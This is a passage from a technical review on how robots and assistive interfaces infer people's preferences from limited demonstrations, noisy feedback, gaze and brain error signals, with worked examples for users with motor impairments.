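The worst results came when the person's and the robot's sets of options each contained routes missing from the other, and only the robot's set included the best route. Average regret in that case was 2.06, with a maximum of 24.7. In one example, the person could choose only between two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot compared it only with shorter routes that had less lava, and inferred that she wanted a long route through lava. An algorithm that invents alternatives could make the same mistake whenever those alternatives are better than the demonstration.

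### When the person meant what she showed

A woman who can spill no less than 75% of her coffee gives the same demonstration whether she is trying not to spill or pouring it into a friend's cup. Suppose the reward for "spill exactly 75%" is one minus the distance from 75%. With β = 5 and a choice set of 75% and 100%, the robot assigns "spill little" and "spill exactly 75%" a probability of 44% each. The two probabilities remain equal however often she repeats the demonstration, so only the prior can favor one over the other.

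If the designer never listed "spill exactly 75%" as a possible goal, the robot assigns 98% probability to "spill little" after three demonstrations. It will then hold the cup level while the person tries to pour. *SARI* (2022) describes a similar failure on a real arm. The robot's only candidate goals were a notepad and some tape, and a participant tried to open a drawer beside the notepad. The robot inferred with high confidence that the notepad was the target and kept pulling towards it, until neither the robot nor the participant could make progress.

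Someone has to choose how strongly a robot corrects people. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025), which presents a later method from the same laboratory, lets the robot replace each demonstrated action with any other within a radius Δ and favour the simplest behaviour that fits. With Δ at zero, the robot copies the person. On demonstrations from 20 students in simulated tasks, performance improved as Δ grew, then fell because the robot began to lose details the students had intended. Too large a Δ can lead to worse performance than copying. Sagheb and Losey recommend a small Δ for experts and a larger one for inexperienced users.

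A disability does not necessarily prevent someone from showing a robot what they want. *SAPS* (2026) includes a case study of a 40-year-old man with quadriplegia who described himself as very experienced in controlling robots. The system blended his commands with those of a pretrained robot model. On the real arm, he worked 15.5% faster with this help and succeeded equally often, but he reported a higher workload and ranked direct control first. His workload under direct control was about half the average for the main study's participants. A robot designed to treat his demonstrations as the limit of his ability would change things he had done on purpose.

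Economists have faced the same ambiguity with people's purchases. In *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019) studied how households chose their car insurance deductible, the part of a claim they pay themselves. A household without savings may ignore high deductibles because it could not pay one after a crash, and an analyst who assumes it considered every option will mistake this for risk aversion. More than three in four households made choices that the model could explain only if they had not considered every deductible. Once the researchers allowed for this, low risk aversion was enough to explain the data.

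Their method assumes only that everyone had some minimum number of options, and it gives a range of answers instead of a single estimate. In the coffee example, a person with at least two of the five options must have shown one of her best four. A 75% spill is among the best four under all three candidates, so the method would keep them all. If the analyst assumed at least three options, the method would reject "spill little", and that rejection would be a mistake for someone who had only two.

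### Later methods and tests with disabled users

Several later methods also try to learn more than a limited demonstration shows. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey train a reward model to score a person's demonstration or correction above automatically altered versions of it. This would again mislead the robot if an altered version happened to be better than the best the person could do.

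In *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) use a person's demonstrations only to learn how close each situation is to the goal, and ignore the commands the person gave. The robot can then look for a faster way to reach the goal, using movements the person's interface did not allow. For a test on a real arm, they collected demonstrations with a joystick that controlled one axis at a time. A robot that copied these demonstrations took 100 seconds to pick up an object, while theirs took 12.

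This helps when the interface slows someone down but she still reaches the goal. It would not help the woman who spills her coffee, since she never demonstrates the result she wants. It could also remove a deliberate detour. In one simulation, the demonstrator travelled along two edges of a grid and the robot learned to cut across the middle, which is an improvement only if they had no reason to avoid the middle.

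Tests with disabled users have covered other questions. *SARI* reports a one-hour remote pilot with a disabled person who operates robotic arms every day. The participant gave six demonstrations across two tasks and three conditions, and steered for less of the time when the robot helped. However, the robot had learned both tasks from experts, so the pilot did not test whether it could infer a wish the participant could not demonstrate. *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots* (2021) includes two disabled users in a study of eating tasks, but its method makes the arm easier to steer and does not estimate a choice set.

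Someone else can also give the demonstrations. In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026), care providers taught a robot assistive tasks over several visits. They may be able to show much more than the people they look after, but the robot then learns what the provider thinks the person wants.

Asking the person to compare two outcomes avoids the problem, because the robot knows which options she had. Bıyık notes in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that comparisons let people teach a robot without controlling it. If the robot asks the coffee drinker to choose between a 0% and a 75% spill, one answer distinguishes "spill little" from "spill exactly 75%" with a likelihood ratio of about 43 to 1 at β = 5. No number of her demonstrations could distinguish the two.

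Each answer to a comparison question carries little information, so a robot that relies on comparisons alone may need many more interactions than one that learns from demonstrations. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) proposes using both. The robot first works out which features of the task the person's teaching has left unclear, then asks comparison questions about those. For the coffee drinker, the unclear feature is how much coffee should stay in the cup.

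## Simulated people with known errors: what a wrong error model costs

To measure the error in a machine's estimate of someone's preferences, researchers need to know what the person wanted. Jonnavittula and Losey told their students what to demonstrate. Other researchers simulate the person. They specify a reward, add an error of known kind and strength, generate the resulting behaviour, and check how closely a learner recovers the reward.

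Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give two reasons for using simulated people. Researchers can't choose which errors a real person makes, because people show a mixture of them. Any method of inferring a real person's reward also relies on an assumption about their errors, so a wrong assumption could go unnoticed. The main experiments date from 2019 to 2022, and work from 2025 and 2026 builds on them.

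### Treating a bias as random noise

Chan and colleagues began with a simulated person who plans perfectly, then changed one part of the planning at a time. A myopic person looks only a few steps ahead. An optimist overestimates the chance of good outcomes. Another type cares only about the most intense moment of an experience. The researchers put these simulated people in 20 small random environments, with 64 candidate rewards in each, and then in a grid world and a driving simulator.

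A robot that assumed the standard model, with β = 10, could end up with a worse estimate than the prior it started with. The biases did far less damage when the robot modelled them correctly. In the grid world, for example, a myopic person walks to a nearby reward because she doesn't see a larger one further off. A robot using the standard model assumes she saw both, and concludes that the far one can't be worth much more to her than the near one.

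Some biases made a person's wishes easier to infer, provided the robot modelled the biases correctly. In the driving simulator, the robot had to work out which of four rewards a driver had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever her reward, so the robot learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. Watching her raised the probability the robot assigned to the true reward from 25% to about 50%.

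In many cases, the robot did better than with the standard model if it assumed the right kind of bias, even at the wrong strength. But it needed a precise model to do better than it did with an error-free person.

### Fitting β to the person

Engineers rarely know which biases a person has, so they might hope that one well-chosen β can stand in for all of them. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested this on simulated people moving around a grid of coloured tiles. Each person gave 20 pieces of feedback on four rewards that the robot already knew, and the robot used this feedback to estimate β. It then tried to infer an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback. The paper compared this robot with one that assumed β = 1 and one that had the true error model.

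When the errors were random in the way the standard model describes, fitting β worked about as well as knowing it. For people who were myopic or judged by the most intense moment, fitting β helped but often left a large gap. For one simulated person with both biases, the robot scored 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with the true model, where 0 is the best possible result and 1 is no better than random behaviour. The difference between the last two scores was not statistically significant.

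Fitting β did not help for optimists. The β that best described an optimist varied from one reward to another, so a value measured on known rewards did not carry over to the unknown one.

Ghosal and colleagues advise designers who cannot measure β to guess low, because with a high guess each mistake sharply lowers the probability the robot gives to the true reward. They argue that a low guess does little harm, but they assume that all rewards start out equally likely. When the prior favors some rewards, a low guess can do harm, as it did for the woman whose three answers of "left" were too few to move her cup from the side that earlier users preferred. Guessing too high or too low can do the most harm to someone who can give only a few answers.

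A wrong β sometimes makes no difference, because a learner that assumes twice the true β can compensate by estimating rewards half as large. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this to show that a learned reward can still carry over to new situations, as long as the rescaled reward is within the range the learner considers. Ghosal and colleagues fixed the overall size of the rewards, which ruled out this compensation and probably explains why β mattered so much in their tests.

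They also ran a small study with seven people aged 21 to 58, who gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls. Fitting β improved what the robot learned from these demonstrations but made little difference to what it learned from comparisons, which the participants answered almost perfectly.

The standard model also treats each error as independent of earlier ones, whatever the value of β. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone who takes a longer route to work four days in a row. The standard model still predicts the shortest route on day five. The paper's alternative assumes that a person picks a policy, meaning a whole way of behaving, and sticks to it, with better policies exponentially more likely to be picked. After the same four days, it predicts the longer route.

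Both models were tested on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook soup together. The standard model predicted the players' moves no better than chance, even though it was given their goal. The new model predicted them nearly as well as a model trained on a large set of human games, and it adapted to each player in under three minutes.

Laidlaw and Dragan left the problem of learning an unknown reward to future work, but their idea is relevant to the woman who could not keep her coffee level. Under the standard model, each repeated spill counted as new evidence that she wanted to spill. If she had settled on one way of carrying the cup, the second and third spills would add little evidence to the first, and the robot would have less reason to be confident in the wrong answer.

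### Learning the errors from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to avoid choosing an error model. They trained a neural network to imitate how a person plans, then searched for the reward that would make the network behave as the person did. Their 12 simulated people included planners who gave in to nearby temptations and planners who misjudged risk, each with and without random noise. They gave the network 8,000 examples of behaviour for each kind of person.

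The researchers scored each method by how much of the possible reward a robot would earn if it acted on what it had inferred:

| What the learner assumed | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| The person makes no errors | 67.0% |
| The person makes random errors of the standard kind | 79.7% |
| Nothing specific, but it knew the rewards for 7,000 of the examples | 89.5% |
| The person is close to error-free, with no rewards known | 86.4% |

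Learning the errors therefore worked better than assuming them, but the network planned imperfectly. For a person who made no errors, an exact planning algorithm earned 98.1%, while the network trained with known rewards earned 86.9%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias.

Their results also show that random noise can do more harm than a systematic bias. The learner that assumed no errors earned 83% to 88% when learning from people with a bias and no noise, but only 8.5% when learning from a person with noise and no bias. The researchers suggest that this happened because a biased person usually still reached the best location in the maze, and the robot needed to know only that location.

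In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) removed much of the loss by not modelling how people plan. They trained a network to predict the reward directly from recorded behaviour, using examples whose rewards were known. It scored close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' test. The behaviour it sees in use must come from the same distribution as its training data, so a network trained on joystick users is not guaranteed to work for someone who steers by breath. Training it for that person would take many examples from people who steer the same way.

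### What behaviour alone cannot show

Suppose a woman always puts her cup on the left. She may want it there. She may want it on the right but always do the opposite of what she wants. Or she may not care and put it there out of habit. All three explanations predict the same behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is general. They call the rule that turns a person's wishes into actions a planner. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward. Observing the person in more situations doesn't help, because for every reward some planner fits the new behaviour too.

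When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The explanation that a person has the opposite wishes and acts against them is about as short as the true one, because it only reverses the reward and the planner. The explanation that she has no wishes and simply acts as she does is probably shorter than the true one, since a realistic account of human error needs a long program. They call this part of the argument semi-formal because program length depends on the programming language.

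*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post that draws on the paper, compares the problem with two physical theories that make identical predictions. A physicist can use either theory, but a robot that has to place the cup itself would put it on the left under one explanation and on the right under another.

Shah and colleagues removed the assumption that people are close to error-free and gave the network no known rewards. Acting on the reward it inferred then earned only 2.6% of what was possible. Yet for the error-free person, this version predicted 72% of her moves in new mazes, compared with 64% for the version that kept the assumption. A network can therefore predict someone's moves well without correctly inferring what she wants.

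### Where the missing information can come from

Most systems separate wishes from errors by assuming that people are roughly good at getting what they want. This is reasonable for someone using their own hands on a familiar task, but it leads to misreading the coffee drinker. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which suggests that they share assumptions about how others err. An engineer who has never used a sip-and-puff switch may not have the right assumptions about the errors of someone who does. Users with impairments may therefore have to supply information that default assumptions cover for other users.

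They can do so through calibration tasks, in which the robot already knows the goal, though Ghosal and colleagues warn that it may be hard to make someone act on a goal that isn't their own. Calibration can also require a lot of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues used 20 pieces of feedback for calibration and only five to learn the reward. For the woman in the cup study, 20 demonstrations would take at least 40 minutes, and her errors might change as she tired. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods of modelling human errors assume a person's behaviour stays fixed, and studies people who are still learning a task. The methods need a similar extension for people who get worse over a session.

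Clinical knowledge requires less effort from the user. A therapist may know that a patient's hard breaths come out soft by the afternoon, but not how often. The therapist then knows the kind of error but not its strength. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, knowing the kind was often enough for an improvement.

The robot can also ask, "Did you mean to do that?" The answer is also behaviour and can be mistaken too, so it settles whether the person meant the action only if the robot has some reason to trust it. A yes-or-no signal that the person rarely gets wrong would work well, but an answer given through the faulty switch could repeat the original error.

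A newer approach takes the missing information from a language model. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* sets a separate β for each answer:

β = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

D is the language model's estimate of the probability that the answer reflects a cognitive bias, θ is the level of D at which the learner starts to discount answers heavily, and k controls how abruptly it does so. The researchers built training data in which three of every four labels favoured a typical human mistake, such as judging a woman more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. A chatbot trained with a fixed β gave the correct answer about 1.7% of the time at every value they tried. With the adjusted β, it was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before this training.

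The method works only when the language model can recognise the mistake. For the 21 kinds of bias that it identified more than 85% of the time, the chatbot improved by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four that it identified less than 55% of the time, the improvement was at most one point. These questions have correct answers that a language model can know, whereas whether "left" is the correct place for the woman's cup depends only on her. The researchers acknowledge that letting a language model decide which answers to discount risks paternalism. Because a low β only reduces an answer's weight, the method also cannot recover a preference that a faulty channel reverses every time.

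### Does a better error model give a better result?

No error model will be perfect, so it matters whether a small flaw in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging result and one encouraging result about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

The discouraging result applies to continuous actions, such as how far to push a joystick. For any data and any assumed model, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. This person is much more likely to take exactly the recorded actions when she has an unusual reward. In the example, one tiny range of actions becomes a billion times more likely. Real people's errors are unlikely to match the data this closely.

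The encouraging result limits the damage:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average divergence between the person and the model

The divergence measures how differently the two behave in the situations the person meets. Halving it halves the limit on the error. The result requires strong log-concavity, which means that as the reward changes, the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards by at least an amount set by c. This rules out an option becoming less popular and then more popular again as the reward keeps changing in the same direction. For example, if making chocolate more valuable leads someone to choose vanilla less often, raising chocolate's value further must not lead them to choose vanilla more often.

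Hong and colleagues then simulated myopic people, people with false beliefs about their surroundings, and people who were still learning. The error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the model of the person. The same happened with recordings of ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. But the researchers merged the ten players into a single model, so the test provides little evidence about a player whose errors differ from everyone else's.

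Schwarzer and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Skalse and Abate that a wrong error model almost always produces a wrong reward. According to their summary, the standard model leads to the right behaviour in the long run only if people choose the best action more often than any other. The switch that registered 40% of presses for B as A violates this condition for many people who prefer B.

The optimistic reading seems justified when designers know what kind of error a person makes and can check their model against her behaviour. If they don't know what kind of error she makes, the model can improve for most users and still be wrong for her.

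### Errors of planning and errors of the channel

Apart from random noise, almost all the simulated errors in these studies are failures of planning. The simulated people are short-sighted or misjudge risk, but they always understand the question. Unlike the coffee drinker, they can carry out any action they choose, and the machine records it correctly. The studies don't simulate a breath that is too weak, a hand that drifts to one side, or a reader who misses the word "not".

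Such errors may behave differently from myopia, which can reveal a driver's wishes because what she does depends on what she wants. A fault that garbles her choice after she has made it, regardless of what she wants, can only remove information. Even a learner given the correct error rates needs about three times as many answers with the faulty switch as with a perfect one to learn that someone wants B 70% of the time.

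Some of these faults also fall outside Hong and colleagues' guarantee. Suppose a switch registers 2% of a person's presses for B as A. As her preference for B grows, the chance of recording an A levels off at 2% instead of falling further, which violates log-concavity. If B is worth one unit more to her than A and β is 1, a learner that doesn't model the fault estimates the difference at 0.93. If B is worth eight units more, it estimates only 3.9. The learner still ranks the options correctly, but it underestimates her strongest wishes most, such as a wish that the arm never come near her face.

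Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that good decisions can look like errors when the data leave out something the person could see, as medical records often do. They look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the person's actions sensible. A robot could use the same idea before counting a user's detour as a mistake, in case its camera missed a glass behind the cup.

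## Gaze and brain interfaces that learn from backspaces and success signals

An error model for gaze or brain activity is hard to write because nobody knows in advance what a particular person's signals mean. Some interfaces learn this from use, and the only feedback they need after each action is whether it was the one the person wanted. If so little feedback is enough, people who find it difficult to give could still train an interface to interpret their signals.

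### Learning from backspaces

Gao, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *X2T*, tried this with typing. Their method adds a learning layer to an existing interface, which they call the default. The default takes an input, such as a webcam image of the person's eyes, and gives each word on the screen a probability of being the one she wants. X2T multiplies this by an estimate from a reward model, and types the word with the highest score:

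score(word) = P(she leaves the word alone | input, word) × P(word | input)

If she then presses backspace, X2T records a 0 for that word and input. If she carries on, it records a 1. After each word, X2T adjusts the reward model slightly to predict these records better. Before any of this, X2T trains the reward model on records of the same person using the default interface.

The method assumes that the user can press backspace without going through the interface, and that she usually deletes wrong words and leaves correct ones alone.

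In the main study, 12 people typed by looking at one of eight words arranged in a circle. The researchers chose the word for each selection, so they knew which word was correct. The default interface became less accurate during the session, perhaps because people moved their heads or the light changed, while X2T's accuracy stayed about the same. X2T was more accurate than the default for 10 of the 12 people, and learning took under 30 minutes, including collecting the starting data.

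The participants adapted too. When the researchers replayed gaze recordings from people using the default interface, X2T did worse than it had when people were using X2T itself.

Gao and colleagues also ran X2T on stored handwriting from 60 people, with a computer supplying the backspaces. They compared the results for four of these people. An interface trained on the first person's writing recognised 99.5% of that person's characters, but under 4% of the characters written by each of the other three.

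The last test was a pilot with one person who had electrodes implanted on the surface of the brain. X2T chose the intended one of four buttons 60.7% of the time, compared with 46.3% for the default. The default never chose the top button, while X2T correctly chose it 70.2% of the time. The default probably failed because the signals or their processing had changed since its training. X2T had learned from 2,913 more recent examples, so some of its advantage may have come from newer data. To save time, the researchers again had a computer supply the backspaces. The pilot therefore shows that X2T can learn from brain signals when the feedback is perfect, but it didn't test whether a person with an implant can provide such feedback.

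### One button press per attempt

Teaching a robotic arm this way is harder, because the arm moves for several seconds before anyone can judge the result. In *ASHA*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) had 12 people steer a simulated arm by gaze. The two tasks were to flip a particular light switch and to reach a bottle on a shelf, sometimes after sliding a door open. After each attempt, which took about 13 seconds, the participant pressed a button to report success or failure.

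ASHA needs little feedback because the arm first trains without a user. It learns to flip any of five switches and to reach either of two bottles, and it compresses these skills into codes of three numbers each. Once a person takes control, the system only has to learn which code goes with which gaze.

ASHA also uses each success to reinterpret the failures before it. Suppose the arm flips the wrong switch twice and then flips a third switch, and the participant reports a success. ASHA then treats the third switch as the goal of all three attempts. It works out the best movements towards that switch for each one and learns to make them in response to the gaze it recorded. With simulated users, this step raised success on the switch task from 54% to 83%. A standard algorithm that had to learn everything from the success signal never succeeded.

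With real participants, ASHA succeeded on 52% of first tries at the switch task, compared with 41% for a non-adaptive interface. On the bottle task, the figures were 74% and 65%. Learning took under ten minutes. Some participants looked straight at the target, others looked well past it, and several exaggerated their gaze when the arm went wrong. Nobody had to specify in advance which strategy a person would use.

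Designers using ASHA have to specify the practice tasks beforehand. Gao, Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapping Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced these tasks with recordings of earlier use. They pre-trained an interface on 1,200 attempts to navigate simulated rooms by gaze, all made by one expert user, the paper's first author. Twelve other people then used it and reported only whether each attempt had succeeded. After 100 attempts, or about half an hour, they were doing better than with an ordinary interface that moved in the direction of their gaze. The expert reached that point in fewer than 20 attempts and eventually succeeded every time.

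In simulation, the success rate was 95% with the recordings and 18% without them. So the success signals were enough only because the interface had already learned most of what it needed from the earlier data. Gao and colleagues found that the method helped most when people struggled with the ordinary interface, which is encouraging for users with impairments. But it also worked better for people whose gaze signals resembled the expert's, and a user with an eye condition may have gaze signals unlike any in the recordings.

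### When an uncorrected error counts as approval

Participants in the X2T gaze study gave wrong labels in only 1.4% of interactions, by keeping a wrong word or deleting a correct one. To test noisier feedback, Gao and colleagues replayed the gaze data and flipped each label with a fixed probability. X2T beat the default over a wide range of flip rates and did worse only at 50%, where the labels are random.

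These flips are symmetric, but someone for whom backspacing takes a lot of time or effort will mostly err in one direction, by leaving wrong words in place. People with ALS, a disease that progressively paralyses the body, often type by gaze, and *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users* reports that they usually type fewer than 10 words per minute. At that speed, retyping a word takes at least six seconds, so a user may leave an error if the reader will understand the sentence anyway. X2T will record the error as a word she wanted. It will do the same if she tries to backspace with a sip-and-puff switch and her breath is too weak to register.

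Suppose the interface types the wrong word half the time, and the user deletes half of these errors. Out of 100 words, she leaves 50 correct ones and 25 wrong ones. X2T records 75 approvals, a third of them for words she didn't want.

Now suppose she looks at "bread" at the bottom of the screen, and the default interface gives "water" a probability of 50% and "bread" 20%. The table shows the scores once the reward model has learned the approval rates exactly.

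| Feedback | Labels that are wrong | Score for "bread" | Score for "water" | Word typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every error corrected | 0% | 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 | 0.5 × 0 = 0 | bread |
| Labels flipped at random | 25% | 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 | 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 | bread |
| Half of errors left uncorrected | 25% | 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | water |

The last two rows have the same share of wrong labels, but X2T can fix the mistake only when the flips are random. If she leaves half her errors uncorrected, X2T can override the default only when the default gives the wrong word less than twice the probability of the right one. If she left one error in ten uncorrected, X2T could override a ratio of nearly ten to one.

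The problem is also hard to notice from backspaces alone. X2T's stated goal is to minimise the total number of backspaces, so a user who gets tired and stops correcting errors will look like one whose interface has improved.

As with the faulty switch, a designer who knows how often the user leaves errors uncorrected can adjust for it. But a test with known sentences may underestimate that rate, because she may correct errors more carefully during a test than in a message to a friend.

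A single false approval could do more harm in ASHA. If a participant gives up after several failures and reports the wrong switch as a success, the system will treat that switch as her goal in the earlier attempts too. In the study, participants' button presses were correct in 98% of attempts, but the researchers had assigned the targets, so participants had no reason to accept a substitute.

Participants also moved on after five failures, and ASHA learned nothing from those attempts because it had no success to work back from. Across all the interfaces tested, participants reached this limit in 20% of switch tasks and 6% of bottle tasks. The discarded attempts may include the gaze signals the system most needed to learn.

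The participants in X2T's gaze study and in ASHA had an average age of 21, and neither paper reports that any of them had an impairment. Gao and colleagues do not describe the condition of the person in their brain-implant pilot. These studies are strong evidence that one reliable bit of feedback per action can teach an interface what a person's signals mean. They do not show how reliable that bit is when the person finds giving it tiring.

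### Asking for confirmation

A system can avoid false approvals by not treating a user's silence as feedback. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* describes an implant that turns attempted speech into text, and its user can mark each sentence as right or wrong with an eye tracker. According to *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a review of such systems, the decoder updates itself with sentences he has confirmed as correct. If he leaves half of them unconfirmed because he is tired, the decoder learns more slowly but does not learn from its uncorrected errors.

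Some evidence suggests that a paralysed person will keep giving this kind of feedback. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* reports on a man with ALS who used a speech decoder at home almost every day. He rated the accuracy of each sentence, and his ratings stayed fairly stable over months. He is only one person, and he had a strong reason to persist because the decoder was how he talked to people.

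When training relies on the user's confirmation, sentences that the decoder garbles may never enter the training data, so it could improve least on the words it decodes worst. Checking afterwards doesn't always recover what the user meant. In the earlier neuroprosthesis study, the researchers could establish the user's meaning in 77.8% of 1,189 conversational sentences, even though they could ask him directly and study the decoded sounds.

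*Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2023) describes a method that needs no feedback. A language model corrects the text that a handwriting implant produces, and the decoder retrains on the corrected text as if it were correct. The researchers note a risk of overfitting to imperfect labels. If the language model changes an unusual surname into a common word, the decoder may learn to make the same mistake. A robot that learned from automatically corrected breath inputs could also learn the corrector's mistakes.

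### Robots that act on gaze and indirect cues

Newer assistive robots often use gaze only to choose a task, which they then carry out on their own. In *Eye-Tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and colleagues, 2026), an experimenter secretly operated the robot while 24 people without motor impairments selected objects by looking at them. The researchers estimated that about 70% of selections would succeed if the system required half a second of gaze. A shorter time would raise that share but also trigger more unintended selections.

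The misses were uneven. People's gaze stayed on the cup for more than half a second in 92% of selections, but on the piece of food in only 38%. The food was small and close to them, and people tended to look down at it without moving their heads, which made the eye tracker less accurate. If someone wanted both equally often, a system with this threshold would record the cup about 2.4 times as often as the food. The percentages come from only 13 and 11 selections, but they show how tracking errors could be mistaken for a preference. These errors might be more common for someone who can't move her head at all.

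Fischer-Janzen and colleagues also surveyed 34 people about the system, including 14 with severe motor disabilities. After watching a video, 17 respondents thought that they, or the people they cared for, could use it every day, and three did not. None of the respondents had tried the system, so the survey couldn't measure how often it would misread them.

In *Eye-Tracking-Driven Control in Daily Task Assistance for Assistive Robotic Arms* (Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and Van Laerhoven, 2026), the user looks at a small picture attached to an object, such as a "drink" symbol on a cup. The system identified the object and the task correctly in up to 97.9% of measurements. The user is then supposed to watch the robot and correct it, but gaze is the only input. X2T's first assumption, that the backspace doesn't depend on the interface, would therefore not hold, and a tracker that misread the command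 could also misread the correction.

*WAFFLE* (Padmanabha, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feeding robot that predicts when a person will want the next bite instead of waiting for a command. It uses a motion sensor on a pair of glasses and a microphone on the throat. The researchers trained it on data from 14 people without impairments. Six of them controlled the robot's approach with a button. For the other eight, a researcher secretly controlled it by watching for cues such as chewing and talking, so part of what the robot learned was a researcher's judgement of when people were ready. Users can also state one preference directly by setting the robot's assertiveness on a five-point scale.

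Most of the 15 people without impairments who tested WAFFLE preferred it to a robot that waited for an open mouth or fed them at fixed intervals. It also worked well for two people with motor impairments in their homes. *Control Without Control* (Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues, 2026) analysed comments on WAFFLE and on CRAFTT, a feeding robot that changes its speed and stopping distance in response to facial expressions, head movements and gaze. Many people felt in control when the robot responded to them. But some WAFFLE users felt they had to stay unnaturally still, and a few preferred opening their mouths because it was a clear signal.

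Only two of the 43 people in the two studies had motor impairments. CRAFTT compares each person's face with their baseline, but someone whose facial muscles barely move might seem comfortable whatever the robot did. Gupta and colleagues also suggest that people who would otherwise depend on a caregiver may feel in control even of a somewhat unreliable robot. If they tolerate more errors, they may object less often, and a robot that learns from objections would treat more of its errors as approved.

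For people who can't provide a separate signal, Gao and colleagues suggest training a classifier to detect feedback in facial expressions or brain activity, potentially including the brain's involuntary responses to errors.

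## Brain error signals used as a reward

An error-related potential (ErrP) is a brief change in scalp voltage that follows an event a person perceives as a mistake. People produce one when they make a mistake, when they learn that a choice was wrong, and when they watch a machine do something they didn't expect. *Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014) reviews the early work on using ErrPs to improve interfaces. When an interface misreads a command, the voltage over the top of the head differs from the response to a correct result: it rises about 200 milliseconds after the person sees the result, drops at about 250 and rises again at about 320. Much of the signal seems to come from the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes.

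ErrPs attract researchers because they require no movement or deliberate answer. A person who leaves a wrong word on the screen because backspacing is tiring may still produce an ErrP when she sees it. People don't have to learn to produce the signal. In two early studies, decoders still worked several months after calibration.

A robot has to recognise the signal in a single recording, where other brain activity can hide it. Chavarriaga and his co-authors put the typical detection accuracy at about 80%. They argue that this can be enough for a robot to learn, because a reinforcement learner can find the best behaviour from noisy rewards as long as detection is better than chance. Their argument covers random noise, but not a decoder that errs mostly in one direction.

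### A robot that learns how much room to leave

Batzianoulis, Iwane and colleagues (2021), in *Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators*, used error-related potentials (ErrPs) to teach a robotic arm how far to stay from an obstacle. The right distance depends on the user, because only some people are happy for an arm to pass close to a glass. The 13 participants were able-bodied and aged 20 to 34. Eight of them sent the arm back and forth past a wine glass, and five used it to pick up and place objects on a cluttered table.

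During the 40-minute calibration, the arm made about 400 motions along randomly varied paths. Participants held a joystick to keep the arm moving and let go when a collision seemed likely, which made the arm swerve away. They let go in about 110 of the motions. The researchers then trained a separate decoder for each person to distinguish the half second of brain activity after a release from a half second of brain activity during a motion the person had accepted.

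In the learning phase, the decoder ran continuously and estimated the probability that each motion had caused an ErrP. The system gave each motion a weight:

w = 1 − P(ErrP)

Inverse reinforcement learning then looked for the reward that maximised

w₁ × L₁ + w₂ × L₂ + … + wₙ × Lₙ

where L measures how well a candidate reward explains each motion. The reward depended on position relative to the obstacle, so it described a ring of preferred distances around the glass. Finally, the system adjusted the arm's safety margin and the strength of its swerve to match this reward, and used the new settings for the next motion.

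The robot therefore treats its own motions as demonstrations and weights each one by the brain signal. Because no weight is negative, a motion the person dislikes counts for less but is never evidence against its path. Suppose half the motions pass 10 centimetres from the glass, which she likes, and half pass at 4 centimetres, which she doesn't. If the learned distance is roughly a weighted average, then with a perfect decoder the robot learns to pass at about 10 centimetres. If the decoder gives the motions she likes a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.3, the distance falls to about 8.2 centimetres. If it can't tell the two kinds of motion apart, the distance is about 7 centimetres, the plain average of the original motions.

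Participants corrected the arm much less often after it began learning. In the wine-glass task, they corrected 60 of 224 motions when the paths were random and 9 of 336 once the arm was learning. In the table task, corrections fell from 41 of 192 motions to 24 of 320. Three starting demonstrations worked as well as five. The learned paths also differed between people, and one participant's paths consistently passed closer to the glass than another's.

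The decoders were about 84% accurate when tested on the half second after a release, and 70% accurate when run continuously during learning. People whose signals decoded poorly corrected the arm more often, which Batzianoulis and colleagues attribute to inaccurate weights.

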